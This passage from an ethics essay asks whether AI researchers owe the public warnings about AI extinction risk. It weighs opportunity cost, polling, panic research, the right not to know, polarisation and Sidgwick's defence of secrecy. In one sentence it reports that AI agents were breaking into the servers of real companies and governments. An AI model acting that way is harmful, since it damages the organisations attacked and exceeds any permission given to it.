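A test like this can't detect very small effects. By the earlier calculation, a warning that saved one listener in a million would easily justify taking a minute from everyone, but a survey of forty towns wouldn't detect the benefit. The campaigner could always claim that her warning had such an effect, but it might equally do a tiny amount of harm, for example by making people slightly less willing to listen next time. Without some evidence that the good effect is larger, she has no grounds for taking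 the minute.

The closest we have to such evidence is discouraging for some warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues say that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. That matters to someone who warns her neighbours only because they might act together, but less to someone who thinks they are entitled to know or might want to change their own plans. People may also have failed to act because nobody told them what to do. If so, a warning that named a practical step could be worth a minute of their attention even where earlier warnings weren't.

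In a conversation, the speaker doesn't need forty towns, because she can ask her neighbour, "Have you heard what some of the people who build AI are afraid of?" The question takes about five seconds. If he has heard it and understood it, she should go on only if she has new evidence or knows of something he could do about it, because otherwise he has better uses for the other fifty-five seconds. The next section discusses how many people would say yes.

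## When the effort could do more good elsewhere

Suppose Ruth spent five hours preparing her one-hour talk at the library. She tests AI systems for a living, so she could have used those six hours to look for a dangerous fault in a new system. If testing would have protected more people than the talk, perhaps she should have done that instead.

Economists call the value of the best other use of her time its *opportunity cost*. The argument from opportunity cost runs as follows:

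1. Time that a person spends informing the public is time she doesn't spend on research, policy or some other good cause.
2. She ought to use her time where it does the most good.
3. For many people who know about AI risk, some other use of their time would do more good than informing the public.
4. So these people often ought not to inform the public.

On this argument, warnings can do good, but a talk that saves one life would still be a mistake if six hours of testing would save two. This is an objection to the claim that Ruth's duty to inform people settles what she should do. Someone who accepts the argument can agree that the duty was real and still think that something better outweighed it.

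### Would she otherwise have been working?

The first premise is true of an hour during Ruth's working day, but often false of an hour outside it. If she talks to a neighbour about AI, she probably gives up only small talk. Speaking can also take more time than she expects, since reporters may ring all week after an article appears.

People can also use this excuse without doing the more valuable work. Suppose Ruth turns down a reporter because her research matters more, then spends the afternoon watching cricket. She is entitled to an afternoon off, but she can't say that research kept her from the interview.

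Taken literally, the second premise would also forbid the cricket, singing in a choir and reading to her son, unless these made her better at her job. It would even forbid her from stopping to shout at the driver by the broken bridge if she was on her way to do something slightly more useful. Ross rejected this premise, and so does Miller.

The argument can rest on the weaker claim that the more good Ruth could do elsewhere, the stronger her reason to do that instead. But then the conclusion no longer follows automatically, because it depends on how much time informing people would take and why she owes it to them.

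### Five minutes, twenty hours and a year

Suppose Ruth gets three requests in one week. Her brother asks what worries her about AI, which she could answer in five minutes. A magazine invites her to write an article, which would take twenty hours. A campaign group offers her a one-year job, which would take 2,000 hours. Suppose also that a year of her research saves ten lives on average (an invented figure).

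| Request | Time | Share of her working year | Lives her research could save in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer her brother | 5 minutes | 1 in 24,000 | 1/2,400 |
| Write the article | 20 hours | 1 in 100 | 1/10 |
| Campaign for a year | 2,000 hours | all of it | 10 |

If a death takes away forty years, 1/2,400 of a life is about six days. Opportunity cost hardly matters here, even though six days sounds like too much to give up for a chat, because Ruth wouldn't have been testing AI systems while visiting her brother anyway. He has also asked her directly, so honesty requires her to answer truthfully or openly decline, and declining would save her perhaps four minutes.

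The article is harder to judge. By the invented figures used earlier, a conversation with a neighbour saves a thousandth of a life by making a good law more likely, or a millionth if it has a thousand times less influence. If 5,000 people read the article and each reading counts as one conversation, it saves five lives or 1/200 of a life. That is either fifty times what her research would achieve in twenty hours or a twentieth of it, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

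Even if a researcher does more good by writing one article than by doing twenty hours of research, it doesn't follow that she should spend a year campaigning, which would take as long as writing a hundred articles. Her first article can describe what she found in her own tests, but by the thirtieth she'll be repeating herself. A year's absence would also harm her research more than a hundred separate breaks of twenty hours, since her team might replace her.

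A more important reason is that decency requires help only when it takes a small sacrifice. It may be reasonable to expect twenty hours from someone who understands a grave danger unusually well, but nobody would call Ruth callous for keeping her job. The case for a year of campaigning therefore depends almost entirely on the good it would do, and it fails if she would do more good by staying in research. She would still owe her brother a truthful answer, because that obligation doesn't depend on whether he is the best use of her time.

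### Leaving it to Owen

If the duty to inform the public is an imperfect one, Ruth must make informing the public one of her aims, but she doesn't have to accept every invitation. She may even be able to do her part through someone else. Suppose she, Owen and eight other researchers at their laboratory agree that Owen will spend one day a week talking to reporters and schools, while the others contribute by taking over some of his tests. The public still gets about 400 hours a year, but all of them come from someone who explains things well, instead of forty from each of ten people, some of whom explain things poorly.

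Now suppose there was never any agreement. Owen speaks because nobody else will, he falls behind with his work, and he gets all the abusive emails. The others mention his talks whenever someone asks what the laboratory does for the public. They are taking advantage of him, even if the public is just as well informed as before.

Ruth may fairly rely on Owen as long as he is doing the job and she takes on some of his work. She can't assume that he is doing it, because if he stops in March and nobody notices until October, the laboratory has neglected its duty for seven months. She also has to tell him what she finds, because he can't warn people about a fault that only she has seen.

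She can't leave everything to Owen, though. He can't answer her brother for her, withdraw a reassuring statement that she made herself, or show the public how many of his colleagues share his fears. A thousand researchers who each spent twenty hours a year on articles would use as much time as ten full-time campaigners, and the ten might well write better. But the thousand names would be more convincing evidence of how many researchers are worried. A joint letter can provide this evidence, and signing it takes each researcher only a few minutes.

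### Why MIRI put research second

People often cite opportunity cost as a reason for researchers to stick to research, but it can also be a reason for them to campaign. MIRI, where Soares works, spent most of the 2010s on the technical problem of making very capable AI systems do what people intend. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

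It gave two main reasons. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about the public. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialist readers reacted sensibly. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

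MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought its other options were worse. It treated communications mainly as a way to support its policy work, though it added that candour is generally a good default. So MIRI accepts something like the second premise, and it left research for the same reason others give for staying, which is that they should work where they can do the most good.

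Lisa, a MIRI staff member who signed a dissenting note, thought that MIRI's *comparative advantage* in the medium to long term was research, meaning that it was better placed than other groups to do that work. She wanted technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and AI companies, and thought these were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the technical problem, so their failure was weak evidence that it couldn't be solved.

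The two sides disagree about the third premise, and both could be right about different people. Someone who has lost faith in her research gives up little by leaving it, but the reader's objection suggests that a young researcher with an untried idea would give up more. MIRI's decision is therefore poor evidence about what Ruth should do, unless her prospects resemble MIRI's.

### What an hour or a dollar buys

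To compare campaigning with research, Ruth would need to know what each achieves. There isn't much evidence about campaigning, and most of it measures whether people are paying attention or say they are worried.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, which took them about three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, including 21 percent who were much more concerned, and about 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that short explanations can easily change people's minds.

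His study shows far less than that. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, whom he thanks for letting him talk at length about AI for months. He didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand, so he relied on participants' own estimates of how much they had changed, made moments after they read a text plainly meant to worry them. He had no comparison group that read about something else. He also didn't check whether the concern lasted a week, or whether anyone understood the argument.

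Wilson also misread one of his statistics. He took the effect size for concern (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) to mean that the texts had a moderate impact, but in his analysis *f* measures how much the four texts differed from one another. If all four had raised concern by the same large amount, *f* would have been zero. The differences he found were also small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.179).

The survey at the Harvard book event was better in one respect, because the organisers asked 89 people the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of existential risk afterwards was 70 percent, if AI development continued unimpeded. But these people had chosen to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of how a talk would affect the general public.

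Money is easier to count. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They began with YouTube channels, and estimated how many "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" each produced per dollar:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The last three terms are weights that Abramovitch and Chen chose by judgement:

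- *Qa* is the importance of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
- *Qf* is how well the video conveys an important message. They set it at 1 for the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety.
- *Qm* is how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants people to hear, from 1 down to −1 for the opposite message.

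They estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, and compared this with other ways to buy attention. Part of the difference comes from the weights, as the unadjusted figures show:

| What a dollar pays for | Minutes watched, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | about 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | about 8 |
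| Robert Miles's channel | about 32 |

Before weighting, Miles's channel does about four times as well as an advertisement. His audience received a weight of 12, which raises his 32 minutes to about 380. Abramovitch and Chen had asked around fifty people about AI safety video makers, and everyone named Miles first. Three people said they worked in the field because of him. These answers are a good reason to give his viewers extra weight, but they don't show exactly how much, and a weight of 3 or 30 would be hard to rule out.

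The basic data were also uncertain. One video maker, initially given a score of 18, corrected his viewing figures and costs, which raised the score to 389. Abramovitch replied that the costs should include the weeks he had worked unpaid. If Abramovitch is right about the costs and the video maker is right about the views, the score is about 120. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was also unsure how much its own videos were worth. It thought an hour of watching might be worth a third as much as an hour reading its website, or only a three-hundredth.

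Even rough figures can help Ruth choose between ways of informing people. Suppose she earns $50 an hour, so the twenty hours her article takes are worth $1,000. At Miles's average, $1,000 would pay for 32,000 minutes of viewing. Her article would match this if 6,400 people each read it for five minutes. If she expects 300 readers, she might reach more people by working those hours and giving the money to a good video maker. But Miles's figure is an average over about ten years, and Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that the next dollar may buy less. A donation also wouldn't tell anyone what Ruth found in her own tests.

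Ruth can't use the figures to decide whether to leave research, because nobody has measured research in the same units, though Abramovitch and Chen hope to compare the two eventually. The weights also suit a campaign for influence better than a duty to inform. On their scale, a man who dies just after watching a video counts for nothing because he can't act on it, and a scrupulously balanced video might score badly on *Qm* because it doesn't push the preferred message. If Ruth owes people information because they are in danger, a minute of the president's time isn't worth a billion minutes of anyone else's.

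### The library or the radio

Suppose Ruth decides to give up a Saturday to inform people about AI risk, though nobody could blame her for staying at home. She can talk to sixty people at the library or to 20,000 on local radio. Must she choose the radio?

The philosopher Joe Horton discussed a version of this question in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one of them by letting the building crush your arms, or save both by the same sacrifice. You don't have to give up your arms, so you may do nothing. But it would clearly be wrong to give them up and save only one child. It seems to follow that if you aren't going to save both, you should save neither, which is absurd, because then both children die instead of one. Horton's answer is that a person who is willing to make the sacrifice must save both. If you are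 willing to lose your arms for one child, you can't use that loss as an excuse for leaving the other.

By the same reasoning, if Ruth is willing to give up her Saturday, she should choose the radio, provided it would be no more trouble and would inform people just as well. But these conditions rarely hold. The library audience can ask questions for an hour, while the radio station may give her only four minutes. She may also find live radio terrifying, and since she could have stayed at home, she is surely allowed to take that into account. Or she might have promised the librarian months ago that she would come.

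Someone who chooses to campaign also doesn't have to pick the subject with the widest appeal. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs gave people a more compelling reason to act than messages about extinction. But if Ruth wants people to know about extinction risk, a popular talk about jobs won't achieve that, even if it would do more good of another kind.

This reasoning can be taken too far. If volunteers hear that a small talk is wrong whenever a bigger one was possible, some will give no talk at all, and the sixty people at the library will learn nothing. A friend who knows a better way to use Ruth's Saturday should suggest it, and Ruth should listen. But she doesn't have to search for the best possible use of the day before doing something good with it.

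### How many people have already heard

How much good Ruth could do by informing people also depends on what they already know. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of American adults surveyed in June and July 2026 had heard nothing about AI. That survey didn't ask about extinction, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September covered a more closely related topic. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

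The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness, uses a stricter test. It asks about 300 Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It reached 34 percent in the latest survey, after the AI incidents of summer 2026. The group warns that the method is rough and that some participants don't take the questions seriously, but the latest rise is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The figure probably understates how many people have heard of the danger, since someone can know about it and still name nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid.

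When pollsters mention the danger themselves, most people say they are worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from two weeks earlier, in which 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

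So if Ruth asks an American neighbour whether he has heard what some AI developers are afraid of, he will probably say yes. A neighbour in another country might not, since these polls cover only Americans. Concern also differs widely within the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent.

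Far fewer people seem to know why experts are worried. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Anyone who believes that will find it hard to see how an AI could escape human control. Wilson's friends often told him that AI is just a machine, with no desires that could turn it against us. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, explained the fear to the Associated Press by mentioning *Terminator*, in which, he said, robots came back and killed everybody. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also quotes him saying he can't do anything to control AI.

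*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The title suggests that voters who thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI don't care. Some may instead think, like Theusch, that they can't affect what happens, or may not have thought about it for more than a minute.

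If a voter has understood the danger and still cares more about her rent, Ruth has no further duty to inform her. Ruth may try to change the voter's priorities, but that is persuasion. If the voter knows only that robots might kill everyone, she has heard the claim without the reasons, and can't judge whether to believe it or which policies would help. People who think extinction is almost certain may not know that most researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought it far less likely, so an honest talk might leave some of these people less frightened.

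Most Americans no longer need to be told that experts fear extinction, so a lay person can do less good by repeating the warning than she could in 2022. Explaining the reasons for that fear takes perhaps twenty minutes rather than ten seconds, and fewer people can do it well, but she can still share a good explanation that someone else has written. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they may prefer to hear the reasons from someone who isn't selling anything.

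This raises the value of Ruth's article, if she uses it to explain what she has found, and lowers the value of spending a year repeating that experts are worried. She can also send the article to her brother, who has seen the headlines, and answer his questions after he reads it.

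## When informing people could itself do harm

Warning the public about AI risk can do harm. In 2017 most people who worked on AI safety thought that only research was useful and that even approaching political leaders should wait. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) reports the reasons he heard when he asked why: nobody yet knew what to ask governments for, regulation might restrict careful developers and leave AI to reckless ones, and the danger was so distant that working on it was like working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff still doubted that telling the public would backfire. Others have feared that blunt warnings would cause panic, distress or a faster race to build AI.

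### Panic

On Memorial Day weekend in 1977, a fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, while about 1,200 people were in its cabaret room. Staff told them to leave, and most filed calmly towards the two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they didn't attack the people in front of them or shove weaker ones aside. The fire killed 165 people. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, concludes that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

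Clarke, a sociologist, found similar behaviour in a burning airliner and in the bombed cities of the Second World War. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told him that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Clarke admits that nobody has proper statistics, because nobody has surveyed all disasters. But other researchers agree with him. Mileti and Peek (2000), for example, rejected the popular myths after reviewing how people respond to warnings of a nuclear plant emergency.

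Officials who expect panic can do great harm by keeping quiet. According to a note later added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), officials and experts who knew in December 2004 that a tsunami might be heading for the coasts of Southeast Asia decided not to warn the public because they feared a panic. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, also because it feared a panic. It apologised that May. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, say the delay put residents in danger.

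In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) suggest that people in power may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and there is less evidence about officials than about crowds. Of the 21 works that Alkalai Tavori and colleagues reviewed, only one tested whether people who believe in mass panic prefer different emergency measures from people who don't.

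A fire is also over in a few hours, while people would have to live with a warning about AI for years, so news of an approaching asteroid would be a closer comparison. Karl (2023), in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies*, concludes that the public probably wouldn't panic at that either, although he has to argue from ordinary disasters. There is now some evidence about how people react to AI risk in particular. In October 2025, about half of American adults told pollsters that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and they carried on with their daily lives. Perhaps few of them believed it in the way that people in a burning room believe in the fire, but if so, one more public talk is unlikely to cause panic.

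Sensible precautions can cause trouble if many people take them at once. Jurkovic advised his readers to keep some cash at home. One household can do this without affecting anyone, but if millions do it in the same week, banks may run short. Clarke recalls that Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, worried about such a rush before the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail, but the rush never came. Someone who recommends emergency supplies can make a rush less likely by telling people to build them up over several months.

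### Distress and the right not to know

Distress is a more likely result than panic. Some people who hear that AI may kill them will sleep badly and enjoy their lives less. *Using Narrative Evidence to Convey Health Information on Social Media*, which is about COVID-19, cites studies suggesting that people become more uncertain and upset when they feel they know too little about a risk, especially a severe and uncontrollable one. Accurate information can help calm them. It may therefore help people who have already seen headlines about AI risk, but people who have never heard of the danger can't worry about it until somebody tells them.

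In an online discussion of a study on how to communicate AI risk, one participant answered this objection by saying that people can handle their emotions and have a right to know, and that nobody should decide for others what is good for them to know. This person had found learning about the danger somewhat stressful but did not regret it, and it had led them to meaningful work. Someone who was just as frightened but found nothing useful to do might feel differently.

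Medical ethics also recognises a right *not* to know. The European biomedicine convention, which *The best interests of the child and the return of results* quotes, entitles people to any information collected about their health, but requires others to respect their wish not to be informed. The usual example is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease. Children of someone with the disease each have a 50 percent chance of developing it. A genetic test can show whether they will, but some people prefer not to take it so that they can live in hope.

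*The Right Not to Know* (Davies and Savulescu, 2020) explains that patients hold this right against particular people, such as their doctors, and not against everyone. If Jane's father tells her that he has Huntington's disease, he gives her unwelcome information about her own risk but doesn't violate her right. Likewise, Ruth isn't her neighbour's doctor, so she wouldn't violate his right by telling him about AI. She might still hurt him needlessly, though, and decency gives her a reason to avoid that.

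Davies and Savulescu also think that a person must know roughly what she is refusing. They discuss John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill says that you may seize him to warn him, but must let him go on if he still wants to cross once he knows. We can safely assume that he would rather be stopped than fall into the river, but not that every patient would rather be informed. A woman who badly wants children may prefer not to be tested because she knows that she would feel unable to have them after a diagnosis.

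Asking people first whether they want to know often reveals the news, even though it seems like a good compromise. A traveller who is asked whether he wants to know if the bridge is safe will assume that something is wrong with it. In Davies and Savulescu's words, "the asking does the telling." Similarly, the woman on the coach would have been frightened as soon as a stranger asked whether she wanted to hear about the road ahead.

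One way to avoid this is to make the same offer to everyone. Doctors offer screening for Down's syndrome in all pregnancies, so a woman learns nothing about her baby from being offered it. A library talk with a plain title works similarly, because people can see what the subject is, and anyone who would rather not hear about human extinction can choose not to attend.

But people who don't want to know can't always avoid finding out. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* imagines a father, Francis, and his son, George, who may both have the gene for Huntington's disease. George wants to be tested and Francis doesn't, but if George tests positive, Francis must have the gene too, and George would find that hard to hide from him. News about AI is much harder to contain than a test result. A wish like Francis's can reasonably stop a friend from raising the subject with him again, but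 if it could keep a whole country uninformed, nobody could ever publish bad news.

A person's wish not to know also counts for less when her ignorance affects other people. Davies (2020) argues in *The right not to know and the obligation to know* that a patient may be obliged to learn about her health if her ignorance would burden others, though her doctor should still respect her refusal. A voter is in a similar position because other people might die as a result of her choice.

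Surveys in which most people say they want medical information don't settle whether to tell them about AI risk. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* points out that such surveys usually ask about accurate, useful information, and seldom about uncertain information that patients can't act on. A warning about extinction is often both uncertain and hard to act on. A hospice patient with a week to live can do nothing with it, and it would be cruel for a visitor to bring it up unasked. A healthy adult with savings, children and a vote can do much more with the warning, so there is much more reason to tell her.

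### When AI becomes a party issue

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns that AI could divide the public as climate change did. As scientific evidence and expert agreement grew, about half of the American public became more sceptical that people were causing climate change. This is probably because people benefit from sharing the beliefs of their friends and neighbours, so arguments that support those beliefs come to mind more easily. If AI risk became one party's cause, members of the other would have a reason to reject it before they had heard the evidence.

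Speakers can make this worse by sounding too certain. If Owen announces that doom is 99 percent likely without giving the assumptions behind the figure, busy listeners will decide that he is mad. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* expressed hope that AI might avoid the polarization seen with climate change, because people didn't yet hold strong opinions about AI and the opinions they did hold didn't follow party lines.

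In YouGov's polls, liberals now worry about AI ending humanity much more than conservatives do, which wasn't so in 2023. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives turned against the idea, as many did with climate change. The polls don't show that warnings caused the gap. Prominent Republicans such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance were arguing against regulation during the same period, and their supporters may have followed them.

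Freitas-Groff thought that careful, friendly outreach needn't polarise people, though confrontational outreach might. This seems plausible, and it gives campaigners a good reason to find speakers whom both parties trust. The risk of polarisation is little reason to keep quiet, because politicians would still talk about AI, and many people would then first hear about it from a politician seeking their vote.

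### Bad laws and quiet researchers

Suppose one company tests its systems for six months before release and a competitor abroad doesn't. A warning about AI risk frightens voters into demanding a ban, and their government bans the careful company's next model. The competitor then takes over its customers, and the warning has made everyone less safe.

This worry was more reasonable in 2017, when campaigners had few specific proposals. Since then, California has passed a law on frontier AI, Australia has decided to create a regulator, and hundreds of scientists have proposed international containment standards. Some of these measures would hardly restrict a careful company. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would require the most change from companies that now hide them. The kind of worldwide shutdown MIRI wants is much riskier, because it would do harm if some countries secretly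 ignored it.

Public ignorance doesn't prevent bad laws either. Legislators will write laws about AI anyway, and if voters know nothing about the danger, the companies' lobbyists will have more influence over what those laws say. A speaker who supports a law should tell people how it could go wrong. If she doesn't know which law would help, she can say so and still inform people of the danger.

Public alarm could also discourage researchers from looking for problems. A laboratory that publishes disturbing test results gets bad headlines, while a rival that runs no tests gets none and looks safer to anyone who only reads the news. After a few years, the first laboratory's managers may decide to publish less or test less. The obvious remedy is to require all laboratories to test and report their results. Until that happens, a speaker who mentions a disturbing result should add that the laboratory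 found the problem by testing for it, and that its competitors' systems may have the same fault.

### Warnings that make people build faster

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American programme that built the first one, though Germany never came close to building its own.

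A warning about AI can lead people to build it themselves. They hear that AI will be enormously powerful and may be dangerous, and conclude that they had better build it before somebody worse does. Some of OpenAI's founders were already afraid of advanced AI in 2015, and they started the company partly to keep Google from controlling it. Staff who wanted more attention to safety later left and founded Anthropic. Karnofsky gives a similar example of a friend who goes off to help her own country win the race.

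This harm could easily outweigh the good that a warning does, because it brings the danger closer. But Roosevelt could act because he had a government, and OpenAI's founders could because they had money and engineers. Ruth's neighbour, a bus driver, has no such means and won't start a laboratory. The objection therefore counts most against telling a few powerful people in private, which someone might propose as a safer alternative to telling the public.

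Ordinary people can still encourage a race by voting for politicians who promise to win it. Ruth can make that less likely by explaining that a country which builds an AI it can't control endangers its own citizens along with everyone else. The objection has also become weaker. In 2015 a warning might have given a billionaire the idea that AI was worth building, but by 2026 every large technology company and major government already had that idea.

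### Warning too early

In 2023, after the first wave of public statements, some people who worried about AI feared that they had won the public's attention too soon. They reasoned that if dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have enjoyed AI's benefits for years without any catastrophe, and would remember 2023 as a silly scare. By then the real danger might be close, and nobody would listen. Others replied that AI would have done so many astonishing things by 2028 that people would take it more seriously. But an astonishing product can still look harmless if it has never hurt its users.

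So far, events have supported the people who were less worried about this. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who name AI among the most likely causes of human extinction has nearly tripled since April 2023. The comparison with climate change in 1900 has also become less convincing, since nine years after Freitas-Groff reported it, AI agents were breaking into the servers of real companies and governments. But 2028 hasn't arrived, and the warnings could still look foolish if a few quiet years follow.

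Waiting to inform people is also risky, because laws and research take time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from five to thirty years from now, and that preparing for it takes ten years. If people start now, the chance that it arrives before they are ready is 20 percent. If nobody tells them for five years, the chance is 40 percent.

A speaker can protect her credibility by being honest about how uncertain the timing is. Someone who said in 2023 that extinction was coming by 2028 will have to explain herself if 2028 passes without it. She could have avoided this by saying that it might take five years or thirty, and that we would need all of that time to prepare.

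### Deciding for other people

Even if Ruth were sure that a warning would do some harm, she would have to ask whether she was entitled to withhold it. Doctors once hid fatal diagnoses from patients to spare them distress. *Is selecting better than modifying?* describes how medicine has moved away from this "paternalistic" model towards letting patients decide with full knowledge. If Ruth keeps quiet because she thinks the public couldn't cope, she makes the same judgement as those doctors, but about millions of people she has never met rather than a patient she has examined.

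Ruth also treats them as unfit to judge a danger to their own lives. The hospice visitor doesn't do this, because he keeps quiet out of respect for one person whose situation he knows. Ruth would keep quiet out of a low opinion of people in general, which the evidence on panic suggests is wrong.

Someone who knows about an AI risk might withhold the news for the general good, for example because she expects voters to demand a bad law. She is then keeping people from interfering rather than protecting their feelings. But she may be wrong about the law, and people who don't know about the danger can't correct her. They also can't object to a risk that somebody else is imposing on them.

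People usually learn the truth in the end. Clarke describes how the US Army, while destroying its old chemical weapons, said none of the chemicals could escape. Some mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then said nobody nearby had been in danger. Researchers found that many people no longer trusted the Army's promises. Clarke fears these people might not believe it in a real emergency.

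### Sidgwick's secret

The best-known philosophical defence of such secrecy comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick reasoned that an act might therefore be right only "if it can be done with comparative secrecy". *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints the passage.

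Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. It would be a disaster if everybody became celibate, but we can safely tell people they may stay single because most want to marry. If we told people they may sometimes lie, however, their dislike of lying would fade and they would do it far too often. So a utilitarian may tell an occasional useful lie, but shouldn't announce that such lies are permissible. He added that utilitarians should also keep fairly quiet about the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right.

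Applied to AI, Sidgwick's reasoning might be that voters who learned about the danger would demand harmful laws, so experts should tell only a few sensible officials and keep secret their decision not to tell voters. Bernard Williams called this kind of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), thought Sidgwick's view was "conspiratorial" because it required the secrecy itself to be kept secret.

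Kant proposed nearly the opposite test. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it couldn't be made public. If an AI laboratory announced, "We tell you about dangers unless we think you would react badly," nobody could take comfort from its silence or its reassurances, so the policy works only on people who don't know about it.

But Kant's test has to be applied carefully. A police raid on the mafia would fail if its date were announced, yet the raid isn't unjust. The *Publicity* entry handles such cases by stating the principle more generally. The police can openly say that they keep the dates of raids secret, and most citizens will agree that they should. Passing the test also doesn't make a policy right. A tyrant with enough soldiers can announce that he will execute rebels without making it harder to do so.

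Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, criticises the more general idea that a moral theory must be one that people could openly accept. He gives two arguments:

1. The requirement begs the question. Utilitarians judge every act by its results, including the act of teaching people a moral theory. Someone who insists that a theory must be fit to teach has simply assumed that they are wrong.
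2. It would rule out almost every theory. Common-sense morality tells us to prevent a disaster if we easily can. In some imaginable case, the only way to prevent one would cause everyone to stop believing in common-sense morality. It would then require us to make people reject it. Eggleston thinks that even Kant's own theory fails in a similar way.

He admits that such cases are unlikely. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) also defend Sidgwick. Singer had earlier applied Sidgwick's point to giving. He thought that if telling people to make great sacrifices for the poor led them to give less, we should publicly ask for smaller sacrifices.

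Eggleston may well be right that a moral theory can be true even if teaching it would be harmful. But hiding AI risk from the public is a policy that some people would adopt towards others whose lives are in danger. Someone can accept Eggleston's conclusion about theories and still think that the public is owed a justification that could be given to them openly. A committed utilitarian won't be persuaded by that, since she will say that a policy is justified by its results alone.

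However, she should worry about the result. Sidgwick defended acts that stay secret, but this policy would be hard to keep secret because thousands of researchers, employees and officials know about AI risk. Some of them resign and publish their reasons, as Coxon did. Once the policy leaked, the public would distrust even the honest experts, and the officials who kept the secret would have had no outside critic to tell them they were wrong about the voters. Sidgwick was also thinking of exceptional acts, such as an occasional lie, whereas this policy would for years keep billions of people ignorant of a danger to their lives.

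### What may be kept back

A laboratory whose AI system can explain how to make a nerve agent could publicly defend a rule of telling people about such dangers but withholding the steps. Almost everyone would accept that rule, because the steps would help an attacker without helping anyone avoid the poison. The laboratory could not publicly defend staying silent about the nerve agent on the grounds that the news would upset people.

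The two kinds of information aren't always easy to separate, because the news that something is possible can itself be a useful hint. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which had been one of the most valuable facts about it. If the laboratory named the nerve agent, it would tell an attacker where to start. It could instead say that its system can help people make a chemical weapon, which is enough for a voter who wants to know whether the system should be on sale.

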